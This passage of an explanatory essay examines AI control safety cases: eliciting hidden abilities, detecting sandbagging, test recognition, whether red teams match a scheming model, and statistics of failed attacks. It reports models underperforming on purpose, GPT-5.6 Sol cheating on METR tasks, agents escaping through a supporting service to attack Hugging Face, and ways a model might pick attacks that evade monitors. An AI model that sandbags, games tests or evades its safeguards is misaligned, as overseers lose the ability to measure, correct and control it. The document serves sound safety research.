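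In his essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris recommends that testers avoid underestimating a model by training it on the task, using good demonstrations, answers they can check, and tasks that gradually get harder. To avoid overestimating it, they need a large supply of varied tasks, so that they can train the model on some and test it on others it couldn't have memorised. More training makes an underestimate less likely but an overestimate more likely.

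### Fine-tuning as a check on hidden ability

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use fine-tuning to rule out hidden abilities. A red team first works out how a model might cause a disaster, then designs safe proxy tasks that any model capable of causing it that way should be able to do. People perform these tasks, and testers fine-tune the model on records of their work. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability.

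Clymer and colleagues list four ways this check could miss an ability:

- The model can do the task, but by a different method from the one in the demonstrations.
- The training process fails for technical reasons.
- There are too few demonstrations, or they are too similar.
- A sufficiently advanced model deliberately resists the training.

They give less weight to reinforcement learning, because it can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt in 1,000 and training compares eight attempts at a time, fewer than 1% of those groups will contain a success to reinforce. The model may then barely improve, even if it could do the task well. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, because it trains the model to imitate demonstrations.

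Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Exploration Hacking*. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, to do badly at coding whenever a cue suggested a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when it saw the cue. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the performance of the most thoroughly trained version. Supervised fine-tuning restored it in about 100 training steps, even though the demonstrations came from a smaller model. In a similar experiment with biology questions, fine-tuning took 10 steps.

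A developer should therefore be more reassured when supervised fine-tuning fails to reveal a skill than when reinforcement learning fails to. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some skill. If supervised fine-tuning reveals such skills 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If reinforcement learning reveals them 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 15%. Both detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a model that sandbags on its own initiative.

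Jang and colleagues had good demonstrations to use, but they point out that testers may not have them in the situations that matter most. If no person or trusted model can do a task well, nobody can show the untrusted model how. Their sandbagging models also reasoned openly about underperforming, and monitors could reliably tell them from models that were simply weak. The experiment doesn't show that models would sandbag without this training. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but were less inclined to actually do it.

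### Finding sandbaggers and undoing sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic to see whether testers could identify sandbagging models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models did worse on certain tests unless their input contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were honest, though the red team had given some of them odd habits to confuse the blue team.

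The blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly suspected all three honest models, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was in fact a sandbagger. The organisers then gave it another 80 hours and let it train the models, but it still got only two of the five right.

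Training was much better at undoing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them and the researchers did it afterwards. Training on other tests worked for the model that underperformed on many tests, but did almost nothing for the one that underperformed only on a hacking exercise.

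A developer setting limits for a red team mainly needs to undo any sandbagging. It has to know how well the model can plan or write code, and a score obtained after training measures this even if nobody can tell whether the model was hiding its abilities before. Taylor and colleagues also recommend that developers train models on the test itself to remove any sandbagging. This will make some honest models look more capable than they are, but giving a red team a little extra help does less damage than wrongly accusing a model of deception.

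The evidence so far comes mostly from models that researchers trained to hide abilities. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, also used passwords to hide abilities and found that fine-tuning generally brought those abilities out best. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in such models than in models that hide them without being trained to. Their contest also had only one blue team and used tests with clear correct answers, which don't exist for a task like planning how to defeat a company's safeguards.

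### When training teaches the skill

The same contest shows how testers can overestimate a model. One demonstration raised an honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 percentage points. On the hacking exercise, one demonstration raised the narrow sandbagger's score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Some of the extra 22 points may reflect real ability that the password didn't unlock, but a tester who attributed the whole increase to sandbagging would have greatly overestimated the sandbagging. The clearest case was noughts and crosses, where most models' scores rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The computer opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

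*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Supervised fine-tuning, the best check for hidden abilities, is therefore also an effective way to add new ones.

The amount of training needed may help to distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. *Bits That Count* measures how much generally useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning. It finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar standard, and that one example is sometimes enough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the theory behind this measure. The earlier *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found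 that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a large model, could recover up to half of the model's missing performance.

So testers should record how quickly a score rises as well as its final level. If one model goes from 20% to 60% after a single example and another needs 5,000 examples to make the same gain, the first probably had the skill already and the second probably learned it. But a model can also memorise a trick from a single example, as the noughts and crosses result shows, so testers need to check the gain on tasks where the trick doesn't work.

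A developer doesn't always need to settle whether a skill was hidden or new. If one example is enough to teach the skill, the red team should be allowed to use it either way, because the model could soon learn it by accident. The question matters more for a skill that takes thousands of expert demonstrations to teach, because the model is unlikely to learn it by accident.

### Margins on easier tasks

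Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers also test models on easier versions of a dangerous task. The margin of safety is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the version that would cause harm. A model that fails at a complete cyberattack might be one step away from succeeding or unable to do even the basics, and only the easier tests can show which.

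Suppose a dangerous attack would take a skilled person 160 hours, and the model can manage only tasks that would take that person one hour. The model's limit would have to double about 7.3 times to reach 160 hours. If it doubles every four months, that will take about 29 months. If the testers had underestimated the model by a factor of eight, it would still take about 17 months, so a large margin can make up for a large measurement error.

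Easier tasks also make the fine-tuning check more reliable, because people can demonstrate them even when nobody can demonstrate the dangerous task. If a model sandbagged on the easier versions too, its margin would look bigger than it is, but testers have the best chance of undoing sandbagging on those versions. The margin can still shrink suddenly if someone finds better scaffolding, the software and prompting that help a model work through a task. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin wide enough to cover such advances.

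### Models that recognise tests

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best.

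These scores were hard to measure. Using the same questions for every model underestimated some models' scores by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the best questions for each model. The results also depended on which AI model had produced the real-use records.

A model can recognise a test without acting differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models all represented test prompts and deployment prompts differently in their internal activity, but this doesn't show that they behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. Still, test recognition has already affected real assessments. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment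 because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

A sandbagging model could hide less if it recognised only some test questions. If it spotted 80% of the questions in a 500-question test and deliberately failed those, it would still try its best on the other 100. Testers who looked at its best work, instead of only its average score, might well notice the skill. That wouldn't help with a kind of test the model always recognised, even if it never recognised another kind.

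A model's ability to detect a test is a bigger problem when testers measure how it behaves than when they measure what it can do after fine-tuning. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, supervised training restored hidden skills even when a cue suggested a safety evaluation. Testers may not need to disguise a test if they can train the model to do the task anyway.

### Abilities that resist the check

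Coordination between copies is harder to measure by training the model, because the training might create the ability to coordinate, as Shlegeris warned. Without the training, a poor result might only mean that the copies weren't trying.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured a related ability without training. They asked more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where the aim was to choose the same answer as someone else without communicating. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would match. If seven out of ten players choose one option and three choose another, that chance is

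(7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) ≈ 53%

compared with 25% if everyone picks at random from four options.

The models often matched or beat people, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. That gap disappeared when the researchers told the models to choose the most culturally relevant option. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. A developer who relied on the original prompt would have concluded that these models were poor at something they could do well with one extra instruction.

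Models from the same family also matched each other more often, which is a problem for a developer who has copies of one model check each other's work. However, the games don't measure the ability that most concerns Shlegeris, because the players didn't have to hide anything from people. The experiment gives a reason to think current models can coordinate, but it doesn't set an upper bound on how well they could do so secretly.

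A model's ability to attack at a precise, very low rate is also hard to measure. To avoid detection, a model might misbehave only once in 10,000 opportunities. To confirm that rate to within about 10%, testers would need to see around 100 attacks, which would take about a million trials. They could train the model to hit the rate, but Shlegeris expects this training to work even if the model lacked the ability beforehand, because the behaviour is easy for a neural network to learn.

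He suggests partial solutions, such as testing similar abilities that seem equally difficult, or plotting how an ability grows across a series of models. For strategy, testers could train a model on less important problems and see whether it gets better at planning in general. These methods might narrow an estimate, but each relies on a judgement about which abilities are alike.

### Three time horizons for one model

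Measurement can go wrong even for ordinary software skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It does not measure how long the model can run.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task forbade. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

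| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range was already wide, but the estimate didn't depend on a scoring choice like the one that changed GPT-5.6's result 24-fold.

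Suppose a company lets people plan the red team's attacks when testing any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would face the weaker red team if the company counted cheating as failure (11.3 hours) and the stronger one otherwise (270 hours). If time horizons double every four months, the gap between those estimates represents about 18 months of progress, which would cut the 29-month margin in the example above to 11 months. If the company instead used the top of the confidence interval, 11,400 hours or more than five years of full-time work, Sol would exceed almost any threshold, and the rule would no longer distinguish it from a far more capable model.

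METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for estimating how much legitimate work a model can do. But it is a poor guide to what an adversary can do, because an adversary wouldn't obey the rules of the task. In July, copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where the ability that mattered was finding ways around restrictions. Counting every cheat as a success would also be misleading, because finding a bug in a test may be much easier than doing 270 hours of skilled work. A developer should record the ability to find and exploit such flaws separately, and allow the red team that ability even if the model's ordinary time horizon is short.

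METR still judged that Sol's software and research skills weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is reasonable, but it means METR relied partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Does the test only have to beat the model?

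Some supporters of control think this standard is higher than necessary. In a LessWrong discussion, *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, one of them argues that testers only have to bring out a model's abilities as well as the model itself could during an attack (which the commenter calls "self-elicitation"), not find everything it could ever do. A deployed model would have to bring out its own abilities without practice and without looking suspicious, and it might not be able to write out its reasoning. A prompt discovered two years later that doubles the model's performance would matter only if the model could have found an equivalent by itself.

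Another reader objected that the model might need only one gap in the safeguards to win, so a developer can't be 99.9% sure of them without understanding the model's abilities directly. The supporter replied that a red team can test a representative sample of attacks, and that generally effective defences should also stop the attacks it missed. Even if the safeguards stop all but one of 20 equally promising attacks, a model that doesn't know which one works has only a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it, so the developer would catch the model 95% of the time.

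This is a good answer to worries about abilities that nobody, including the model, knows how to use, but it is weaker where the model knows something the testers don't. A model that knows its safeguards well may be able to tell which of the 20 attacks will work, which would raise its chance of success from 5% to 100%. A sandbagging model also knows which abilities it is hiding and can use them as soon as it stops holding back, whereas the testers have to overcome its resistance to measure them.

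The assumption that a model gets no practice has also become less safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they had learned in tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour searching for a flaw in its sandbox. To match that kind of self-elicitation, testers need to give the model as much time, and as many copies to work with, as it would have in deployment. If an outsider could fine-tune the model, testers also need to draw out its abilities as well as the outsider could. Even the supporter accepts that bringing out abilities is probably the main technical difficulty with control evaluations.

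### Widening the red team's allowance

The upper bounds in the worked profile must therefore allow for more than statistical error. Suppose a model solves 20% of 200 planning problems when testers simply prompt it, and 35% of 200 new ones after they fine-tune it on demonstrations. Allowing for chance in a sample of that size raises the upper bound to about 41%.

The testers also need to know how much ability their method tends to miss. They could hide a known skill in several copies of the model, as in the contest that Taylor and colleagues describe, and have other testers who don't know the answer try to measure it. If the worst result recovers only 70% of the true score, the upper bound becomes 41% / 0.7, or about 58%. The red team could then use a human-written plan in 58% of its runs instead of 20%.

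Sample size accounts for only about 6 of those extra 38 points. Adding thousands of questions would make the score look more precise but leave most of the error, so the developer would do better to improve its demonstrations or try a different elicitation method. It should also be wary of the 70% figure, because a skill that testers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that a model hides itself.

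The developer can lower the bound if it has good evidence that fine-tuning taught the skill, for example if the score rose only after thousands of demonstrations and the model won't receive similar training in deployment. If different methods give very different estimates, as they did for Sol, the red team should get the highest ability that the evidence doesn't rule out. There is no reliable test for secret coordination, so that ability should have no limit, but the other abilities in the profile can keep their limits.

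A wider allowance won't always require a company to do more. If attacks succeed 3% of the time with the red team at 20% and 4% of the time with it at 58%, a company that accepts 5% can stop measuring. If attacks instead succeed 9% of the time with the red team at 58%, the company has to strengthen the safeguards, restrict what the model may do, or find a better test of planning.

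## How does a safety case argue that its red team was good enough?

Even a red team with generous permissions can miss an attack that the model would have found. A safety case that relies on a control evaluation therefore needs a red-team adequacy claim, which is the claim that the red team was at least as good an adversary as the model would be.

### The control argument, claim by claim

Clymer and colleagues set out a standard form for the whole argument in 2024. It has two prerequisites: nobody can steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards, and the control measures really do restrict the model. The developer then has to support five claims:

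1. The red team has designed safe proxy tasks, such as getting a harmless flaw past the monitor, and a model that fails them could not carry out the attacks the team has identified.
2. The model fails these tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability to do them.
4. The model will remain incapable for as long as the developer uses it, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.
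5. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the model and its users at identifying strategies for causing harm.

The second, third and fourth claims are about measuring ability. The first is limited by which attacks the red team thought of, because the proxy tasks cover only the attacks on its list. If the fifth claim is false, the model can succeed with an attack that isn't on the list even if the other four claims are true.

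Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some attacks, so the argument depends heavily on what counts as a sufficiently good red team. To show that a team can compete with human misusers, the developer has to work out who those misusers might be, what resources they have and how much they want to cause a catastrophe. For attacks by the model itself, the developer could offer evidence that the model plans badly and is unlikely to think of an attack the team missed.

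In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of a control safety case. According to Feakins and colleagues, the sketch builds directly on this framework.

### Competitive, or more capable?

Balesni and colleagues want the red team to be better than the model at subverting the control measures, because otherwise the team's failure to subvert them isn't strong evidence that the model would fail too.

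The two standards lead to different bounds. If the red team is more capable than the model, its best success rate is an upper bound on the model's. If it is only competitive with the model, the developer has to say how far behind it might be. For example, if the red team succeeds at most 1% of the time and the model could be up to three times as effective, the bound is 3%, which is low enough for a company that accepts 5%. If the model could be ten times as effective, the bound is 10%, which is too high. So the weaker standard can be enough when the safety margin is wide, but only if the developer can justify its estimate of the model's advantage.

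Nobody knows how to measure that multiplier. The developer would have to compare the red team with the model attacking in earnest, and a scheming model has no reason to show its best attack during a test. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no reliable way to show that the red team is more capable than the model. They list four reasons why this assumption may be plausible for now, but think it unclear whether it could hold at all for sufficiently capable models.

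The first is the red team's freedom to fail and try again, which can make up for a large gap in ability. If a team tries 50 unrelated ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, it has a 92% chance of finding an attack that works. A model with a single attempt would need a 92% chance of success to match it. But the model could also get many attempts under a design that Balesni and colleagues mention, in which the system quietly replaces suspicious work with the output of a weaker, trusted model, without involving people.

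The red team may also know things the model doesn't, such as the company's security protocols, but this advantage lasts only while the model can't learn them. Balesni and colleagues suggest keeping details of control measures secret and preventing copies of the model from sharing what they learn about them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a lot of information, so a developer should check what its models can read and whom they can message before relying on this advantage in its safety case.

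Extra tools are the easiest advantage to verify, since the developer can compare the team's tools with the model's. The example from 2024 was a search engine, which many AI agents now have too. The advantage can also change during a model's life. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. If they do, a red team with a search engine would have an advantage over a model in training, but might lose it once customers start using the model.

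Finally, the team can get help from AI models that the developer trusts, though these are less capable than the model under test. Their help can narrow the gap but probably not close it, because a helper as capable as the model under test would usually be just as hard to trust.

### Models that outperform people

Clymer and colleagues think developers might be able to show that a red team is competitive with AI systems that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, measured by economic value. They are more doubtful about systems whose work people can't reliably evaluate, such as those that write thousands of pages of specialised research a day. A system that produces superhuman research might also produce superhuman plans for evading its safeguards.

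The chance to learn from failure should last the longest of the four advantages, because it depends on how the safeguards respond to a failed attack, not on how clever the attacker is. Private knowledge is less durable, since a very capable model could infer more of what the company hides. Trusted helpers become less useful as the capability gap between them and the model under test grows.

Clymer and colleagues also point out that a model can't spend all its computing power on planning an attack, although they aren't sure how far this argument goes. A model that could divert 1% of its thinking without anyone noticing would get one hour of planning from 100 hours of work, while the red team might have months. If Shlegeris is right that a clever person could often find a near-optimal strategy in under an hour, the red team's extra time is much less reassuring than it would be if good plans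 took months.

### When AI does the red-teaming

Developers can avoid part of this problem by putting the model on the red team. OpenAI already has its strongest models attack its research systems. It also recommends that developers test their containment with checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from frontier training runs, The Indian Express reports.

If the red team includes the model under test, along with people to help it and more time than it would have in deployment, the team is at least as capable as the model. The remaining doubt is whether the model tries its hardest, since a scheming model could withhold its best attack. Fine-tuning may not undo this form of sandbagging, because nobody can demonstrate an attack that only the model has thought of.

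People can check an AI red team's successful attacks by running them again, but this doesn't work when the team reports finding none. Developers can partly address this by planting flaws in a copy of the safeguards and counting how many the team reports. If a developer plants 20 flaws and the team reports them all, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the team would report at least 86% of similar flaws. Human red teams could take the same test. But a scheming AI that recognised the planted flaws could report them and still hide the real ones.

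A checkpoint also gets out of date, so the developer should repeat the test as training continues or leave a margin for what the model has learned since.

In August 2026, OpenAI expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the red and blue teams use the same family of models, they may overlook the same attacks, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. Using another developer's model for one of the teams would make this less likely.

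### The attacks that nobody tried

Supporters of control expect generally effective safeguards to also stop attacks that the red team misses. If the red team finds 19 of 20 equally promising strategies and the safeguards stop all 19, they will probably stop the twentieth too, unless the blue team tailored them to those 19.

A simple formula called the rule of succession gives a rough idea of how probable. If the safeguards have stopped all n strategies tested so far, the chance that they stop the next one is

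(n + 1) / (n + 2) = 20 / 21 ≈ 95%

This assumes that, before the tests, the safeguards were equally likely to stop any share of the strategies. It also assumes that the strategy the team missed is no better than the ones it found, which is harder to defend. Red teams find the attacks that occur to people like them, so the ones they miss aren't random. The blue team often has the same training and will have designed the safeguards with the attacks the red team finds in mind.

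Suppose there are 90 familiar strategies and 10 strange ones, and the safeguards stop every familiar strategy but only half of the strange ones. A red team that thinks only of familiar strategies never succeeds. A model that chooses at random from all 100 succeeds 5% of the time, and a model that thinks only of the strange ones succeeds 50% of the time.

One supporter of control estimates a 10–20% chance of something like this for early AI systems useful enough to transform the world, and expects that there would probably be warning signs. That may be a reasonable risk for a research programme to take, but it is a serious gap in a safety case that has to show a risk as low as, say, 0.1%.

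A developer can estimate how many strategies its red team missed by having two teams work separately and comparing what they find. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many from the first catch reappear in the second. If each team finds 20 strategies and 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The teams have found 24 between them, so about one is missing. If only 8 are the same, the estimated total is 50 and the teams have found 32, so about 18 are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same strategies, so the second team should be as different from the first as possible.

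The developer can also check whether the safeguards work only against attacks that the blue team has seen. Balesni and colleagues suggest limiting what the blue team learns about the red team's successful attacks. The red team could keep five of its 20 strategies secret until the safeguards are finished. If the safeguards stop those five as well, the developer has some evidence that they would work against other unseen attacks.

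### What 300 failed attacks show

With good safeguards, a red team may report no successes at all. If a model makes 300 independent attempts and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 failures. If a deployed model could make 20 attempts without anyone noticing, keeping its chance of succeeding at least once below 0.1% would take about 60,000.

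The trials have to be independent. If the red team ran ten versions of each of 30 tasks, and the result depended only on the task, it has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

The bound also applies only to the strategies the team tried, in the proportions it tried them. Testing more strategies covers more of what the model might do but leaves fewer trials for each.

| How the team divides 300 failed attempts | Upper bound on the average strategy | Upper bound on the best strategy |
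|---|---|---|
| 1 strategy, 300 attempts | 1% | 1% |
| 3 strategies, 100 attempts each | 1% | 3% |
| 30 strategies, 10 attempts each | 1% | 26% |

If the model can tell which strategy is best, the right-hand column applies. A team can improve on those figures by first exploring many strategies and then spending most of its trials on the most promising ones. None of the figures cover strategies the team didn't try.

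The same is true of the tasks. Suppose that one task in 1,000 gives a coding assistant unusual access, and that an attack during such a task always works. There is a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen tasks won't include any of these tasks. The average success rate is 0.1%, so the 1% bound is correct, but a model that waits for one of them will succeed every time. Red teams should therefore test the most dangerous tasks far more often than they occur in normal use.

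Clymer and colleagues discuss a similar problem with rare failures of models that developers hope are trustworthy. Carmakers face this problem too, because they sell many more cars than they can thoroughly test, so a fault that never appears in testing may appear on the road. Engineers therefore add redundancy, such as separate brakes for each wheel. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But Clymer and colleagues warn that a model might find one strategy that fools all the monitors, so the developer has to test the safeguards together.

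### How safety engineers record doubt

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a forecast from the confidence that people should have in it, using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. For a red team, the forecast might be that attacks succeed 1% of the time. The developer also has to say how confident it is that the team was adequate.

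If that confidence is 80%, and attacks would succeed 30% of the time if the team was inadequate, the expected success rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

Running ten times as many trials might cut the 1% to 0.1%, but the total would still be 6.1%. Raising confidence in the team from 80% to 90% instead would lower the total to 3.9%. After the first few hundred trials, the developer would probably do better to hire a second team than to run more trials with the first.

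Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0. The developer first builds a logical argument from evidence to the main claim. It then searches for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument, and tries to resolve them. Finally, it records the doubts that remain and decides whether they are acceptable.

The claim that the red team was good enough is open to all three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as outsiders quickly finding an attack that the team missed. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence for the claim, for example if the software that counted successes may have been faulty. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact but breaks its link to the claim, as when all 300 attempts involved writing code but the assistant also manages servers.

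Under this method, developers must write down such links as separate claims. Barrett and colleagues give the invented example of a company that claims it could take a dangerous model offline quickly because it has tested an emergency procedure. The link between the test and the claim is that the test resembled real conditions, and the defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the procedure under pressure. OpenAI had a similar problem in June 2026, when its on-call staff saw no need to stop the ExploitGym run.

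Small doubts about each part of a safety case also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. The control argument also has seven components, counting its two prerequisites. If a developer is 99.3% confident in six of them and 80% confident in its red team, its overall confidence is about 77%, and being certain of the other six would raise that only to 80%.

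A second red team can help, but how much depends on how different it is from the first. In this method, a new piece of evidence E₂ changes confidence in a claim C, which already has the support of E₁, by the ratio

P(C | E₂ and E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose a first red team finds no flaw, and we are then 70% confident that the safeguards would stop the model. If there is a flaw, a second team of similar people might miss it 90% of the time, so if they also find nothing, our confidence rises only to 72%. If the second team is instead very different and would miss the flaw only 40% of the time, finding nothing raises our confidence to 85%.

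Many practitioners distrust this sort of arithmetic. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, say that the absolute figures mean little and that developers should use them only for comparisons. A developer would therefore be misusing the method by reporting 77% as a measured fact, but the comparison is still useful here because it shows which doubt matters most.

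### Red-teaming a finished model

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins and colleagues at York, makes the more basic objection that research on safety cases for frontier AI borrows the name from industries such as aerospace but leaves out much of the practice. That research mostly tries to justify deploying a finished model. In other industries, developers start the safety case before they build anything and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it passed its test flights.

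They also criticise how some of these arguments are built. In one published framework, the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence was enough. A control safety case that goes straight from "the red team failed 300 times" to "the model can't defeat the safeguards" has the same flaw.

Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", where people write a safety case only to approve a decision they have already made. They see a similar concern in a criticism by Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

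The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers understand why a wing stays on much better than developers understand why a model behaves as it does, and because a model, unlike a wing, might look for weaknesses in its tests. Developers will probably need adversarial tests for longer than the York researchers' examples suggest. Records from development could make those tests more convincing. If a developer can show which documents about its safeguards were in the training data, it has better grounds for saying that the red team had more information about them than the model did.

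The claim that a red team was good enough can also become false after deployment. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers may become less vigilant after months without an incident, while the model may learn how the safeguards work. They recommend regular simulated attacks, since a red-team exercise in the first week doesn't test how reviewers perform months later.

Researchers also disagree about who should look for flaws in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues want a competent outside team to write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But they don't object to criticism itself, and Barrett and colleagues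 also recommend outside challengers, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases during training

OpenAI has since moved part of the argument earlier, to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Hugging Face attack began during an internal evaluation, which shows that waiting until deployment can be too late.

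The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. For that stage, they recommend that the red team repeatedly attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could interact with during training. Attacking those services addresses a gap that OpenAI knows about, because its agents escaped through a supporting service in July.

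OpenAI also wants someone to argue against each safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a dissenting report looks for flaws in the argument and gives its own estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond, and each senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. This is close to the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed, although an employee may find it harder than an outsider to write that the company's red team was too weak.

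In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

That month OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will examine, among other claims, whether strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion. thezvi also complains that the assessors get less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The subversion claim is about whether the model would turn against its developer under pressure, while a control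 evaluation tests whether it would succeed. Both depend on how good the red team is, so Apollo will have to defend the word "strong" much as a developer has to defend "sufficiently competitive".

In December, OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A red team that was good enough for one model might therefore be too weak for another with the same perplexity.

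## What have developers' risk reports assumed about their models?

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published four reports on the risk that one of its models would undermine the company's work. A model might falsify safety research, for example, or leave a flaw in the company's software for a later model to exploit. To estimate this risk, Anthropic had to judge how capable an adversary its model could be.

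In a control safety case, a developer assumes that its model is hostile and argues that its safeguards would stop it. Anthropic instead argues mainly that its model is not hostile, and that a hostile version would not be skilled enough to hide its hostility for long.

| Report | Model | Claim about ability | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Very low, but not completely negligible |
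| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Can do only limited reasoning out of sight | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cannot reliably carry out complex tasks in secret | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | The company's models | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Low |

### October 2025: a model that gives itself away

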